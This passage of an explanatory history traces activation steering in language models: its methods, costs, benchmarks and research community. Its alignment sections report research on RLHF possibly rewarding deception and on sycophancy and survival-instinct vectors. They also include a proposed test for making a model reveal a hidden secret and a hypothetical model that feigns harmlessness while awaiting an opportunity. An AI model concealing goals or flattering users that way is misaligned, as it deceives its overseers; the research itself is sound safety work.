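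### The libraries that followed

Several libraries have since made steering a standard operation. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a library for intervening on PyTorch models, and the first figure in its paper shows an inference-time intervention. The example code prompts TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, with "Once upon a time there was a". At each step it adds the word embedding for "happy" or "sad", multiplied by 0.3, to the output of the feed-forward module in every layer. This is simpler than ITI because it doesn't require training probes or choosing attention heads, and the complete program fits in the figure.

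The library's tutorial, Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene*, now includes a lesson on ITI. A repackaged version of Li's intervention for the Llama 2 chat model is only about 0.14 megabytes, according to Hugging Face's *intervenable honest llama2 chat 7B*, because the user adds it to a separate copy of the original model. Generation with it takes about 1.8 times as long as usual, although Li and colleagues had claimed almost no slowdown for ITI. The difference probably comes from the general-purpose code that runs around each layer, since the intervention's arithmetic is a single addition.

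Panda-guard is not the only project to reuse the RepE code that Zou's group released. Theia Vogel built *repeng*, a library for making control vectors, partly from that code (Vogel, 2024). She also wrote the vgel.me post in which she steered Mistral-7B. In her instructions for *repeng*, she warns that it can't train vectors for mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral, in which only some parts of each layer run for a given token. She thought this could be fixed with some work.

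IBM's toolkit for steering models has a tutorial, *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, that uses the original setup from Li's group, with LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA and a probe for every attention head. Users can follow the method step by step, but they need a GPU with enough memory to hold the model.

### Running the model on someone else's computer

Hooks work only where the model runs, so the user has to hold all of it. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, tried to remove that requirement. Bau is the last-listed author here too. Their software separates the edit from the machine that carries it out:

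1. The user writes the edit in ordinary PyTorch notation inside a marked block of code.
2. NNsight, the library, does not run the edit at once. It records the steps as a graph that shows which activations to read, what to compute from them, and where to put the result.
3. The user runs the graph on their own machine or, by setting one option, sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service with large models already loaded.
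4. The service runs the model with the edit inserted and returns only the values that the user asked to save.

NDIF lets users access a model's activations without holding its weights. A company could offer the same access to a commercial model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that commercial interfaces lack this access. NDIF itself runs open-weight models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

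The NNsight paper also shows how many lines of code a library saves on a simple edit. Its example sets three neurons in one feed-forward module of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, which makes the model continue the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Steering would add to the activations instead of replacing them, but the programming is the same. The edit takes six lines with a standard PyTorch hook and three with NNsight. This is a small saving, and anything a user can write with hooks can also be written with NNsight. The library helps more with models that don't fit on one laboratory's hardware.

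### What the libraries and newer models can explain

All of these libraries came out after the 2023 papers, so they can't have started the method's popularity. They are partly a result of it, since Wu and colleagues could open with an inference-time intervention because readers already knew the idea, and Vogel's library exists because of RepE. The libraries may have made the method more popular, especially among people who would not have written a hook themselves.

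Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside, and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Among papers since February 2023, when LLaMA was released, 60.6% still studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, even though better open models existed. They attribute part of the gap to engineering and infrastructure, though they are also offering a product to close it. The sample covers interpretability as a whole, so the share may differ for steering papers.

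If steering followed the general pattern, much of its early growth was on weak models that had been available for years, and LLaMA contributed less to its spread than its use in the ITI and RepE papers suggests. However, later comparisons of steering methods mostly use chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which suggests a larger role for newer models. Researchers could use these models to steer properties such as refusal, which GPT-2 doesn't have in any useful sense. Open chat models probably did more to widen the range of behaviours that people tried to steer than to interest them in steering.

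## Cost compared with fine-tuning

Low cost is the next candidate for why steering spread. In their August 2023 paper, Turner and colleagues claim that ActAdd takes far less computation and effort than fine-tuning or RLHF, and Li and colleagues make a similar claim for ITI. Several separate costs sit behind the word "cheap":

- labelled data, meaning examples that somebody has marked as having or lacking the property
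- the computation that turns those examples into a vector
- the search for a good layer and strength
- the extra time that the model takes whenever someone uses it with the vector

### What the groups claimed

Turner and colleagues write that ActAdd needs "as few as 2 samples", probably meaning one pair of prompts. They concede that the user still has to search for the prompt, layer and coefficient, which makes the method less convenient than ordinary prompting.

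Li and colleagues say that ITI finds its heads and directions with "as few as 40 samples", but in their abstract they give the number as a few hundred examples. Both figures probably describe the same data, since 5% of TruthfulQA is about 40 questions, each with about seven labelled answers, or roughly 290 answers in total. They used another 5% to choose the number of heads and the intervention strength, so the smallest complete version of ITI used 81 questions. The Alpaca result used far more, half of the benchmark at a time.

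At run time, ITI's constant vectors can sit in the layers' biases, so the cost is close to zero. ActAdd's overhead is less obvious, and Turner and colleagues measured it. They timed each model on a batch of 32 random sequences of 64 tokens, then timed it again with ActAdd, and computed

premium = (time with ActAdd / time without it) − 1.

The slowdown from ActAdd stayed roughly flat across Meta's OPT models and fell with size across the GPT models. The models tested ranged from 124 million to 2.7 billion weights. The timing included the passes that compute the vector, which a user could run once and save, so the test overstates the slowdown in repeated use. The test only indirectly supports the claim that the method will add little time on the largest models, since those are hundreds of times bigger.

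Some steering methods, such as RepE's LoRRA, require training. The 2025 survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* also describes BiPO, which optimises a vector so that adding it makes desired outputs more likely and undesired ones less likely. The claims that steering takes fewer resources than fine-tuning apply to ActAdd, ITI, CAA and RepE's reading vectors.

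### The memory bill for a 7-billion-weight model

A model the size of LLaMA-7B has 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream vector. At two bytes per number, a steering vector for one layer takes up about 8 kilobytes. The model takes up about 14 gigabytes in the same format, and a user needs that much memory just to run it.

Full fine-tuning needs several more numbers for every weight. The backward pass produces a gradient, which is the direction and amount by which the weight should change. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages per weight. Training often uses four bytes per number, because the updates are tiny and a coarser format can round them away. The total is

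7 billion × 4 bytes × (1 weight + 1 gradient + 2 averages) = 112 gigabytes.

Training also requires storing the activations of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them. In 2023, no single common GPU could hold 112 gigabytes, while a good gaming card could hold 14 gigabytes.

That comparison favours steering, but it assumes that the fine-tuner adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices:

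W' = W + B·A.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, then B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Applying this to two matrices in each of the 32 layers gives about 4.2 million. Only these need gradients and running averages, so the extra memory is about 67 megabytes, plus the stored activations.

QLoRA, from a group at the University of Washington, goes further by storing the frozen weights at four bits each.

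| Method | Model weights | Everything else, without stored activations |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28 GB | 84 GB |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 14 GB | 67 MB |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 3.5 GB | 67 MB |
| One steering vector | 14 GB | 8 KB |

With LoRA, the frozen model takes up nearly all the memory, and steering requires loading the same model. The steering vector is thousands of times smaller than the LoRA adapter, but the adapter takes up only 67 megabytes, so the difference mattered little in 2023.

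### Counting the passes

A forward pass produces the activations at every layer and head, so reading more of them takes almost no extra compute. ActAdd therefore needs only two forward passes to get its vectors for all layers. ITI runs the model once on each of the 5,918 question-answer pairs and trains all 1,024 probes on the same saved activations. These total about 776 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes, and each probe has only 128 weights, so an ordinary processor can train the probes.

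Finding a good layer for a steering vector can take much more computation than extracting the vector. To find the best layer for the wedding vector, Turner and colleagues generated 200 completions of 40 tokens at each of 48 layers, or 384,000 tokens. The "Love" and "Hate" prompts used to extract another vector contain six tokens in total. Outside a research experiment, a user could generate only a handful of completions and reuse settings that worked for a similar vector, but testing would still take most of the computation in ActAdd.

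Fine-tuning needs a forward and a backward pass for each example, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as a forward one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; the conference version lists Panickssery as Nina Rimsky) allows a direct comparison because it tests CAA and fine-tuning on the same data. The largest dataset had 1,000 contrast pairs, so computing the vector took 2,000 forward passes. One round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, or about as much work as 3,000 forward passes. The researchers then tested the vector at every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1 on 50 questions, which adds 3,200 short passes for the 7-billion-weight model with its 32 layers.

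By this count the two methods need about the same amount of computation, but their measured times differ more. Fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two L40 GPUs, while extracting a vector took less than five minutes on one. Steering therefore used at most a quarter of the GPU time, though this saved only about fifteen GPU-minutes on rented hardware.

### The argument from cheapness

The case that low cost made steering popular rests on the following premises:

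1. A steering vector costs much less than fine-tuning a model to behave the same way.
2. In 2023, the cost of fine-tuning kept many people from changing how models behave.
3. Those people took up steering because they could afford it.

The first premise is true when steering is compared with full fine-tuning or with RLHF, which needs large amounts of human feedback. The 2023 groups had these comparisons in mind. Turner and colleagues add that training a frontier model takes millions of times more computation than running it, but that ratio appears to describe training from scratch, which nobody would do just to steer a model towards a topic. Compared with LoRA on the same examples, the advantage shrinks to a small multiple. The premise is also true only if the vector changes behaviour as much as fine-tuning does, which is an empirical question.

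The second premise is weaker, because fine-tuning was becoming cheap at the same time. Stanford's Alpaca team reported in March 2023 that it had spent less than $500 generating training examples with an OpenAI model. Fine-tuning then took three hours on eight GPUs, which the team priced at under $100 on most cloud services. QLoRA, which appeared on 23 May, between the ActAdd post and the ITI preprint, reported fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. A researcher who could run LLaMA-7B in June 2023 could usually fine-tune it too.

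Prompting is a problem for the third premise because it costs less than either fine-tuning or activation steering. It needs no access to activations and works on commercial models. If price were the main reason for choosing a method, people who couldn't afford fine-tuning would have written better prompts. Low cost also doesn't easily explain why steering was discovered in 2023, since running two prompts through GPT-2-XL was already cheap in 2020.

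Steering still gives faster feedback than fine-tuning. A user who dislikes the effect of one prompt pair can write another within minutes and see the result immediately. Fine-tuning on a new trait requires collecting examples and training again, although each run may cost only a few dollars. The quick feedback is a good reason for a curious person to try steering, even if it isn't the best way to control a model.

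### Does CAA add anything to fine-tuning?

A vector could also be worth using if it did something that fine-tuning could not. Turner, a co-author of the CAA paper, predicted that subtracting a sycophancy vector would add to the benefits of fine-tuning. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. One critic expected that training a model against sycophancy would be enough to remove it.

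Turner's reason was that the two methods learn different things from the same example. Each example in the CAA data is a question with two possible answers, A and B. Fine-tuning raises the probability p of the right letter, and the strength of the training signal on that letter's score is 1 − p. Once p reaches 0.99, the signal is only 0.01, so fine-tuning can learn almost nothing more from that example. CAA runs the model on each answer and subtracts one set of activations from the other, and this difference can stay large however confident the model is.

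In the first results, both methods brought sycophancy close to zero in free-form answers. The critic's side took this to mean that the vector added nothing. Turner replied that it could not have added anything, because no sycophancy was left to remove, and offered to run a harder test.

The paper's figures for Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights are less tidy. GPT-4 rated the free-form answers from 0 to 10 for sycophancy. The multiple-choice score is the average probability of the sycophantic letter. Lower is better in both columns:

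| Model | Free-form answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Sycophancy vector subtracted | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Fine-tuning did much better than the vector on the kind of question it was trained on, but made no difference to free-form answers. The vector did better on those, and Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA generalises where fine-tuning fails. But the free-form results are weak evidence for either method, because the untouched model scored only 0.58 out of 10 for sycophancy, which left little to remove. The vector lowered this to 0.26, a total drop of 16 points over 50 prompts, which two answers could account for. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations lowered its free-form score, but the vector alone still did better.

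The fine-tuning also seems to have gone wrong when the aim was to increase sycophancy. The resulting model chose the sycophantic letter on only 44% of test questions, worse than guessing, and scored 0.00 on free-form answers. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the learning rate or the number of rounds, and they say that CAA would add less to a better baseline. They also trained on a single letter per question, whereas fine-tuners normally use whole answers, which carry much more information about how the model should write.

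The other six behaviours are a better test because they leave more room for change. For corrigibility, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, adding or subtracting the vector moved the free-form scores further than fine-tuning alone, in both directions. The hallucination score rose from 3.28 in the original model to 3.96 after fine-tuning against hallucination, but fell to 3.02 when the vector was also subtracted. For survival instinct, fine-tuning raised the score from 4.75 to 8.86 or lowered it to 0.00, while the vector alone reached only 5.66 and 4.28. Across all seven behaviours and both directions, fine-tuning alone had a better score than the vector alone in nine of fourteen cases. The vector can therefore add something to a quick fine-tune, but it is usually weaker by itself.

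### AxBench

The CAA comparison covered seven behaviours and one rough version of fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu's group also wrote the pyvene library and used it for the steering. They had an interest in steering doing well, which makes their unfavourable result more credible.

They used Gemma-2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion weights and steered each at two layers. The test has four steps:

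1. For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 answers that work the concept in. Another 72 ordinary answers come from the model that is to be steered.
2. Each method learns from these 144 examples. The prompting baseline instead uses a prompt that a language model has written for the concept.
3. The steered model answers ten everyday instructions with up to 128 tokens each, at 14 different strengths. Five instructions serve to pick the strength and the other five to score it.
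4. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and an answer with a 0 in any rating scores 0. An answer that praises the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

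| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| RepE's reading method (LAT) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 |
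| Probe weights | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Vector found by gradient descent | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

The full fine-tuning score covers only 20 concepts. Each of the other scores for a single model is an average over its two layers.

The difference of means, which CAA and ITI use, scored about a quarter as high as prompting and less than half as high as LoRA. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, was the only steering method that came close to LoRA. It trains its vector by gradient descent, with a loss that also rewards detecting the concept, so it needs the backward passes that the difference of means avoids.

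The costs in AxBench also weaken the earlier claims. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Needing only two prompts therefore saves very little when language models write the data. Steering also required 140 trial answers per concept at each layer, and a judge to rate them, to choose and test the strength, whereas prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to choose.

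AxBench may understate what a simple vector can do. Many of its concepts concern particular words rather than traits such as honesty, and Wu and colleagues did not search for the best layer. They also averaged activations over the tokens of finished answers, which was the least effective place to read them in Ye and colleagues' tests. Better extraction could narrow the gap, but it would have to raise the score almost fourfold to match prompting.

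The vectors did better at detecting whether a text contains a concept. The difference of means had the best average score, 0.942, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. This resembles the gap Li's group reported between what a probe can read in a model and what the model writes.

### Side effects and reliability

A steering vector that adds no computation at run time may still reduce the quality of the output. In AxBench, stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score for every method. In the early layers, steering too strongly also made the target concept appear less often. Panickssery and colleagues limited the size of their multipliers because larger ones damaged the text.

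"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" reports that CAA barely affects general knowledge, measured with MMLU questions cut down to two options. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. Guessing gives 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. Adding the same vectors did no such harm, but a developer would want to subtract them.

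Li and colleagues used ordinary web text to measure how far each method moved LLaMA-7B from its normal behaviour. KL divergence, which measures the change in the next-token distribution and is zero when nothing changes, was 0.40 with ITI and 0.01 after fine-tuning on the same 5% of TruthfulQA. The loss on web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48 with ITI and fell to 2.10 with fine-tuning. This comparison favours fine-tuning because the researchers alternated the TruthfulQA training with training on web text to prevent such damage. The shares of truthful answers were almost equal, at 49.1% for ITI and 47.1% for fine-tuning, so ITI's lead in the combined score came mostly from more informative answers.

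An average effect can also hide failures. Before steering, a user can measure how well the contrast pairs agree, which Braun linked to reliability. This measurement uses the same forward passes that produce the vector. Low agreement warns that steering may be unreliable but doesn't fix the problem.

### The gap in 2026

Two papers from May 2026 report that steering can do better on AxBench. One of them, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), defends sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features". Each feature has a direction that a user can add as a steering vector. These vectors averaged only 0.165 in the original benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen find that they come close to LoRA's score when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. They call their paper a partial rebuttal, and even matching LoRA would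 leave autoencoders behind prompting.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, claim to have the first learned method that consistently beats prompting on the benchmark. Their method, FLAS, drops the assumption that one fixed vector suits every token. It trains a network that takes an activation h, a time t and a description of the concept c, and returns a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the activation should move:

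dh/dt = v(h, t, c).

The user starts from the model's own activation and follows this velocity in several small steps. If the velocity were the same everywhere, the activation would move in a straight line and end at h plus a multiple of v, as in ordinary steering. Jin and colleagues find that the learned paths curve and differ between tokens. Without tuning for each concept, FLAS scored 1.015 on held-out cases with the 2-billion-weight Gemma and 1.113 with the 9-billion-weight one. The score of 1.113 is only slightly above the 1.07 that prompting reached in the original AxBench, and the two scores may come from different test cases.

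FLAS trains one network for many concepts, so adding a new concept takes little compute once the network is trained, whereas ActAdd requires no training at all. Fixed vectors from a few prompts remain well behind prompting on this benchmark, consistent with what Heyman and Vandeputte found. When Wu and colleagues moved from the smaller Gemma to the larger one, prompting's score rose by half while the difference of means gained nothing, so the simple vectors may be further behind on much larger models.

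## Alignment researchers and the spread of the method

Prompting takes less work than steering and usually controls a model better, so people who kept working on steering probably wanted something other than an easy way to control models. Many of them worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. They hoped to change a model's goals or its honesty without rewarding it for pleasing people, and to find out whether it contains information that its answers leave out.

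### Control without training for approval

A model trained with RLHF can earn its reward by being right or by telling raters what they want to hear. Li and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for developing ITI, arguing that deception may be the best strategy for a model trained to please an annotator. ITI still depends on human labels, but it never rewards the model for an answer, so it can't train the model to flatter.

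Turner's team made a similar argument in their May post, writing that a model fine-tuned to produce nice-sounding words "might just memorize nice token outputs" for the situations it saw in training. They hoped a vector would instead strengthen goals the network already had. This hope came partly from shard theory, the idea that training gives a network many separate drives, each triggered by particular situations. Turner thought people should be able to choose which goal a network pursues while it runs, without fully understanding how it works. He believed his team had already done this with the maze agent.

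They also made a practical argument for steering. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which may invalidate what researchers have learned about it. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an explanation of them still holds.

The team hedged these hopes, writing that the technique might allow only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". They expected that it couldn't fully replace RLHF even in the best case. They could make GPT-2-XL mention a vector's content whatever the prompt, but they could not give it a conditional instruction, such as following the word "goose" with a special phrase. This limit matters for safety because most safety rules are conditional, requiring a model to refuse some requests and answer others.

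Zou and colleagues went further than Li's group in avoiding human labels. They point out that unlabelled texts carry no annotation bias, which they consider important for extracting "superhuman representations". If a model came to represent something that people don't understand, nobody could label examples of it correctly.

### Getting a model to reveal what it hides

The May post includes a proposal from Tristan Hume for testing whether steering can bring out something a model is holding back:

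1. Tell a capable model to keep a secret, such as "I hate dogs", unless the user gives a password.
2. Question it until it is clear that it keeps the secret.
3. Find a vector for being unable to keep secrets, and add it to the forward passes.
4. See whether the model now gives the secret away in a range of situations.

Turner estimated a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months of work. An advantage of the test is that the researcher knows the secret and can check the answer. If a model had learnt to hide its goals during training, researchers would have no known answer to check against.

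A reader of the December post on CAA considered that harder case, in which a model has goals of its own and gives the harmless answer to every test question while it waits for an opportunity. Fine-tuning the model on harmless answers would only reinforce the pretence. CAA also uses activations from the answer that the model would never choose, and the reader thought that steering with the resulting vector might make the model start to reveal its reasons. But the reader also wondered whether a researcher could instead simply write the unwanted answer into the prompt and let the model continue.

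Turner replied that it wasn't clear this would work, and gave an analogy for why the activations might hold more. Someone who has learnt always to turn towards the donut shop has nothing left to learn from that choice, but they still want donuts more when they can smell them. Subtracting their mood at the station from their mood at the shop gives a "donut vector", which would make them want donuts anywhere. He said he didn't know whether language models have anything like moods.

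The disagreement is about whether a model's activations contain information that even the right prompt would not bring out in its text. The RepE tests on TruthfulQA offer some evidence that they do, since reading the activations usually identified true answers more often than asking the model to rate them. But nobody had given those models an incentive to conceal anything, so the tests show little about deliberate concealment.

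### Where the researchers were

| Work | Researchers | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | Language-processing researchers, who published in the Findings of ACL | To learn whether a trained model already contains what it needs to write a given sentence |
| ActAdd, 2023 | Independent researchers and people from SERI MATS | To redirect a network's goals without retraining it |
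| ITI, 2023 | A group at Harvard University | To close the gap between what activations show and what the model writes |
| RepE, 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, seven universities and EleutherAI | To make AI systems more transparent and safer |

SERI MATS, a training programme that began in late 2021, pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future, gave Turner's team a grant. ACL is the main conference on computational linguistics, and its Findings volumes contain papers outside the main programme.

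Of the 21 people who wrote the RepE paper, 11 list the Center for AI Safety as an affiliation. The paper presents honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking as the problems its methods should help with, and it includes a risk sheet on the long-term effects of the work on advanced AI. Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. They think RepE can already address much of that field's long-term goal of understanding networks well enough to make them safer.

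### Whether interest in alignment led to the discovery

All three 2023 groups had safety in mind, while the 2022 group was asking a question about language models. Interest in alignment is therefore more likely than LLaMA to be a trigger that ActAdd and ITI shared. The timing also fits, since SERI MATS was about a year and a half old when the ActAdd post appeared, and contrast-consistent search, which gave Li's group part of the problem it worked on, was six months old.

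But people with no particular interest in alignment had also added vectors to activations. Subramani and colleagues steered GPT-2 and averaged sentiment vectors in 2022, and White computed his smile vector for images in 2016. The two groups that found function vectors in October 2023 were trying to explain in-context learning. They are a weaker example, because ActAdd and ITI were already public and either group may have borrowed from them.

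Hendrycks made a similar point about task arithmetic in a comment on the May post, asking what it implied about the need for researchers to be motivated by existential risk. Task arithmetic differs from steering more than he acknowledged, but the earlier record supports his general point, since researchers did not need to worry about AI risk to invent steering.

Interest in alignment still shaped what each group did. It seems to have led Turner's team to the method, because they wanted to change an agent's goals and tried subtracting activations to do it. Li's group had already learned to edit activations in the Othello project, so their concern with truthfulness mainly gave them a use for the technique. Zou's group already knew of steering, and their interest in alignment gave them a reason to apply it to honesty, power-seeking and a dozen other topics.

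### From the May post to CAA

LessWrong's moderators added the May post to the site's curated list, which promotes posts to a wider readership. The moderator who announced this was uncertain how useful the method would be but wanted to see more work on it. On 25 May, the reader who had called it the most impressive achievement in alignment ranked RLHF above it, but still believed that "activation editing" had opened up more promising directions.

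Besides the reader who got the method running on LLaMA-7B, others tried it too. One found a way to steer towards French using sentences that start in English and switch to French at different points. Another added the method to a tool for studying agents that move around a grid, and tried a range of coefficients to see how behaviour changed.

Nina Rimsky, who later published as Nina Panickssery, took the method furthest. She worked with Turner through SERI MATS in the summer of 2023 and wrote a series of posts on using steering to reduce sycophancy and to help with red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Red-teamers normally have to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave, but changing the activations can provoke the behaviour without one. By October, Zou and colleagues were treating the forum as part of the literature, citing three of her posts and a series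 by Turner's team.

Her work led to CAA, which she published in December 2023 with Turner and four others. CAA replaces ActAdd's handwritten pair with a set of multiple-choice questions. The researchers read the activations at the letter of each answer, hoping to capture the point when the model was "ready to explain" its choice. Later experiments by Ye and colleagues also supported using activations from just before a behaviour.

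Turner had predicted that the vector would beat few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains sample answers. In the December results, it did so on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. One reader pointed out that on the 13-billion-parameter model, sycophantic samples raised sycophancy more than the vector did, though the vector was better at lowering it. Samples without sycophancy seemed to increase it slightly, which suggested that something was wrong with the prompts. One of the researchers agreed that the comparison was unfair. The team had not written the samples to have the strongest effect, and had told the model to be "honest" in every condition. The exchange did not settle which method was better, but readers had found a weak baseline months before the work reached a conference.

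ITI was published more conventionally, at NeurIPS in December 2023. CAA, which had grown out of forum posts, followed at the ACL conference in Bangkok in August 2024, where Panickssery and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper Award and a second award for work on ethics, bias and fairness. The same research community had published the 2022 steering vectors.

### How far it has spread

Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of the main ACL-family conferences and NeurIPS for keywords. Adding their figures for the two gives these yearly totals:

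| Year | "Steer" | "Prompt" | "Fine-tune" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 9 | 91 |
| 2021 | 4 | 37 | 150 |
| 2022 | 17 | 266 | 216 |
| 2023 | 28 | 764 | 345 |
| 2024 | 71 | 1,313 | 555 |
| 2025 | 188 | 1,795 | 659 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers on steering rose almost sevenfold, while the number on prompting slightly more than doubled. Prompting still had nearly ten times as many papers in 2025. About two-thirds of that year's steering papers appeared in ACL-family venues, so much of the growth was in language-processing research.

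The counts are rough. "Steer" is an ordinary verb, and its use rose fourfold between 2021 and 2022, before any of the 2023 papers appeared. The NeurIPS count for 2023 also leaves out ITI, one of the papers that started the trend, because its abstract doesn't contain the word.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* covers more than 130 papers and reports that over 100 had appeared within a year. Of the 87 papers in its statistics, which were published up to August 2024, academics alone wrote 58, academics and companies together wrote 19, and companies alone wrote 8. Only one group, which worked on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had steered a leading commercial model.

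Sixty of the 87 papers proposed improvements to the method, 22 mainly applied it to a problem, and 3 set out to evaluate it. Researchers were producing new versions much faster than they tested existing ones, which may be why the poor AxBench scores did not appear until 2025. They ran 164 of 229 experiments on models without RLHF, so open chat models may have mattered less to the early growth than later comparisons suggest.

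By 2026 researchers were using steering well outside alignment. Ostermann and colleagues give examples such as switching a model between languages and reducing hallucinations in models that process images. *ASA* (2026) applies steering to agents that call software tools. These agents have to choose between writing ordinary text and writing a command that another program can run, and a small formatting error makes the command useless. ASA uses separate directions for different kinds of tool and a confidence check to control when to apply them.

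*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, from October 2026, describes steering methods that now include curved paths and networks that generate the intervention, as well as fixed vectors. It also finds that evaluation is still fragmented, with separate benchmarks for areas such as safety, reliability and control across languages.

CAA began on a forum and has become a standard point of comparison. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) calls it a "widely-adopted baseline" but mistakenly credits it to Pres and colleagues, who had written about how to evaluate steering.

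Publications do not measure practical use, however. Braun says that inconsistent effects and poor generalisation hinder the adoption of steering in real applications. Ostermann and colleagues note that users still rely on custom code and manual tuning, and call for libraries of ready-made vectors like the existing libraries of fine-tuned adapters.

### Competing names

Subramani and colleagues introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022, and most later groups kept it. Names for the technique as a whole have varied more.

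Turner's team coined the term "activation engineering" in the May post for all techniques that steer a model by changing its activations, and presented it as a complement to prompt engineering and fine-tuning. They call their own method "activation addition", which replaced the "more assumption-laden" name "algebraic value editing".

Li and colleagues used the term "activation editing" for ITI in June 2023. They may not have been the first to use it, since the LessWrong reader who revised his or her praise on 25 May had already done so.

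Zou and colleagues introduced the term "representation engineering" in October 2023 for an area they called "emerging." They took "activation engineering" to mean adding vectors to a frozen model, and wanted a name that also covered reading a model's activations and training its weights. The word "representation" reflects a debate in neuroscience. One school explains thought through connections between individual neurons, and the other looks at patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou's group preferred the second approach.

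No one group has a clear claim to the name "activation steering." By 2024 it was common enough to be a search term for the survey of 130 papers, and recent work on evaluation mostly uses it.

Researchers have since treated these names as near-synonyms. Braun writes that activation engineering is "also called" representation engineering. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues use Zou's term for the field and list "activation steering" among their keywords. They describe their survey as the first review of the subject, but the survey of 130 papers, published by another group the same year, is also presented as the first comprehensive one.

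The names ActAdd, ITI and RepE made the 2023 methods look further apart than they are. ITI's formula reduces to adding one vector per layer, and RepE's simplest form of control is the same addition. Someone who searched for "activation editing" in the summer of 2023 could have missed the ActAdd post. The larger survey left both "activation editing" and "activation engineering" out of its search terms, but it also followed citations to ActAdd, ITI and RepE, which would have recovered many of the papers.

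Broad names can instead mislead by covering too much. "Representation engineering" includes LoRRA, which trains extra weights, so a count of papers under that heading includes some closer to fine-tuning than to ActAdd. Starting a search from three 2023 papers also makes the field look as if it began that year. A survey that started from the 2022 paper, or from the work on images, would show a longer and more gradual development.
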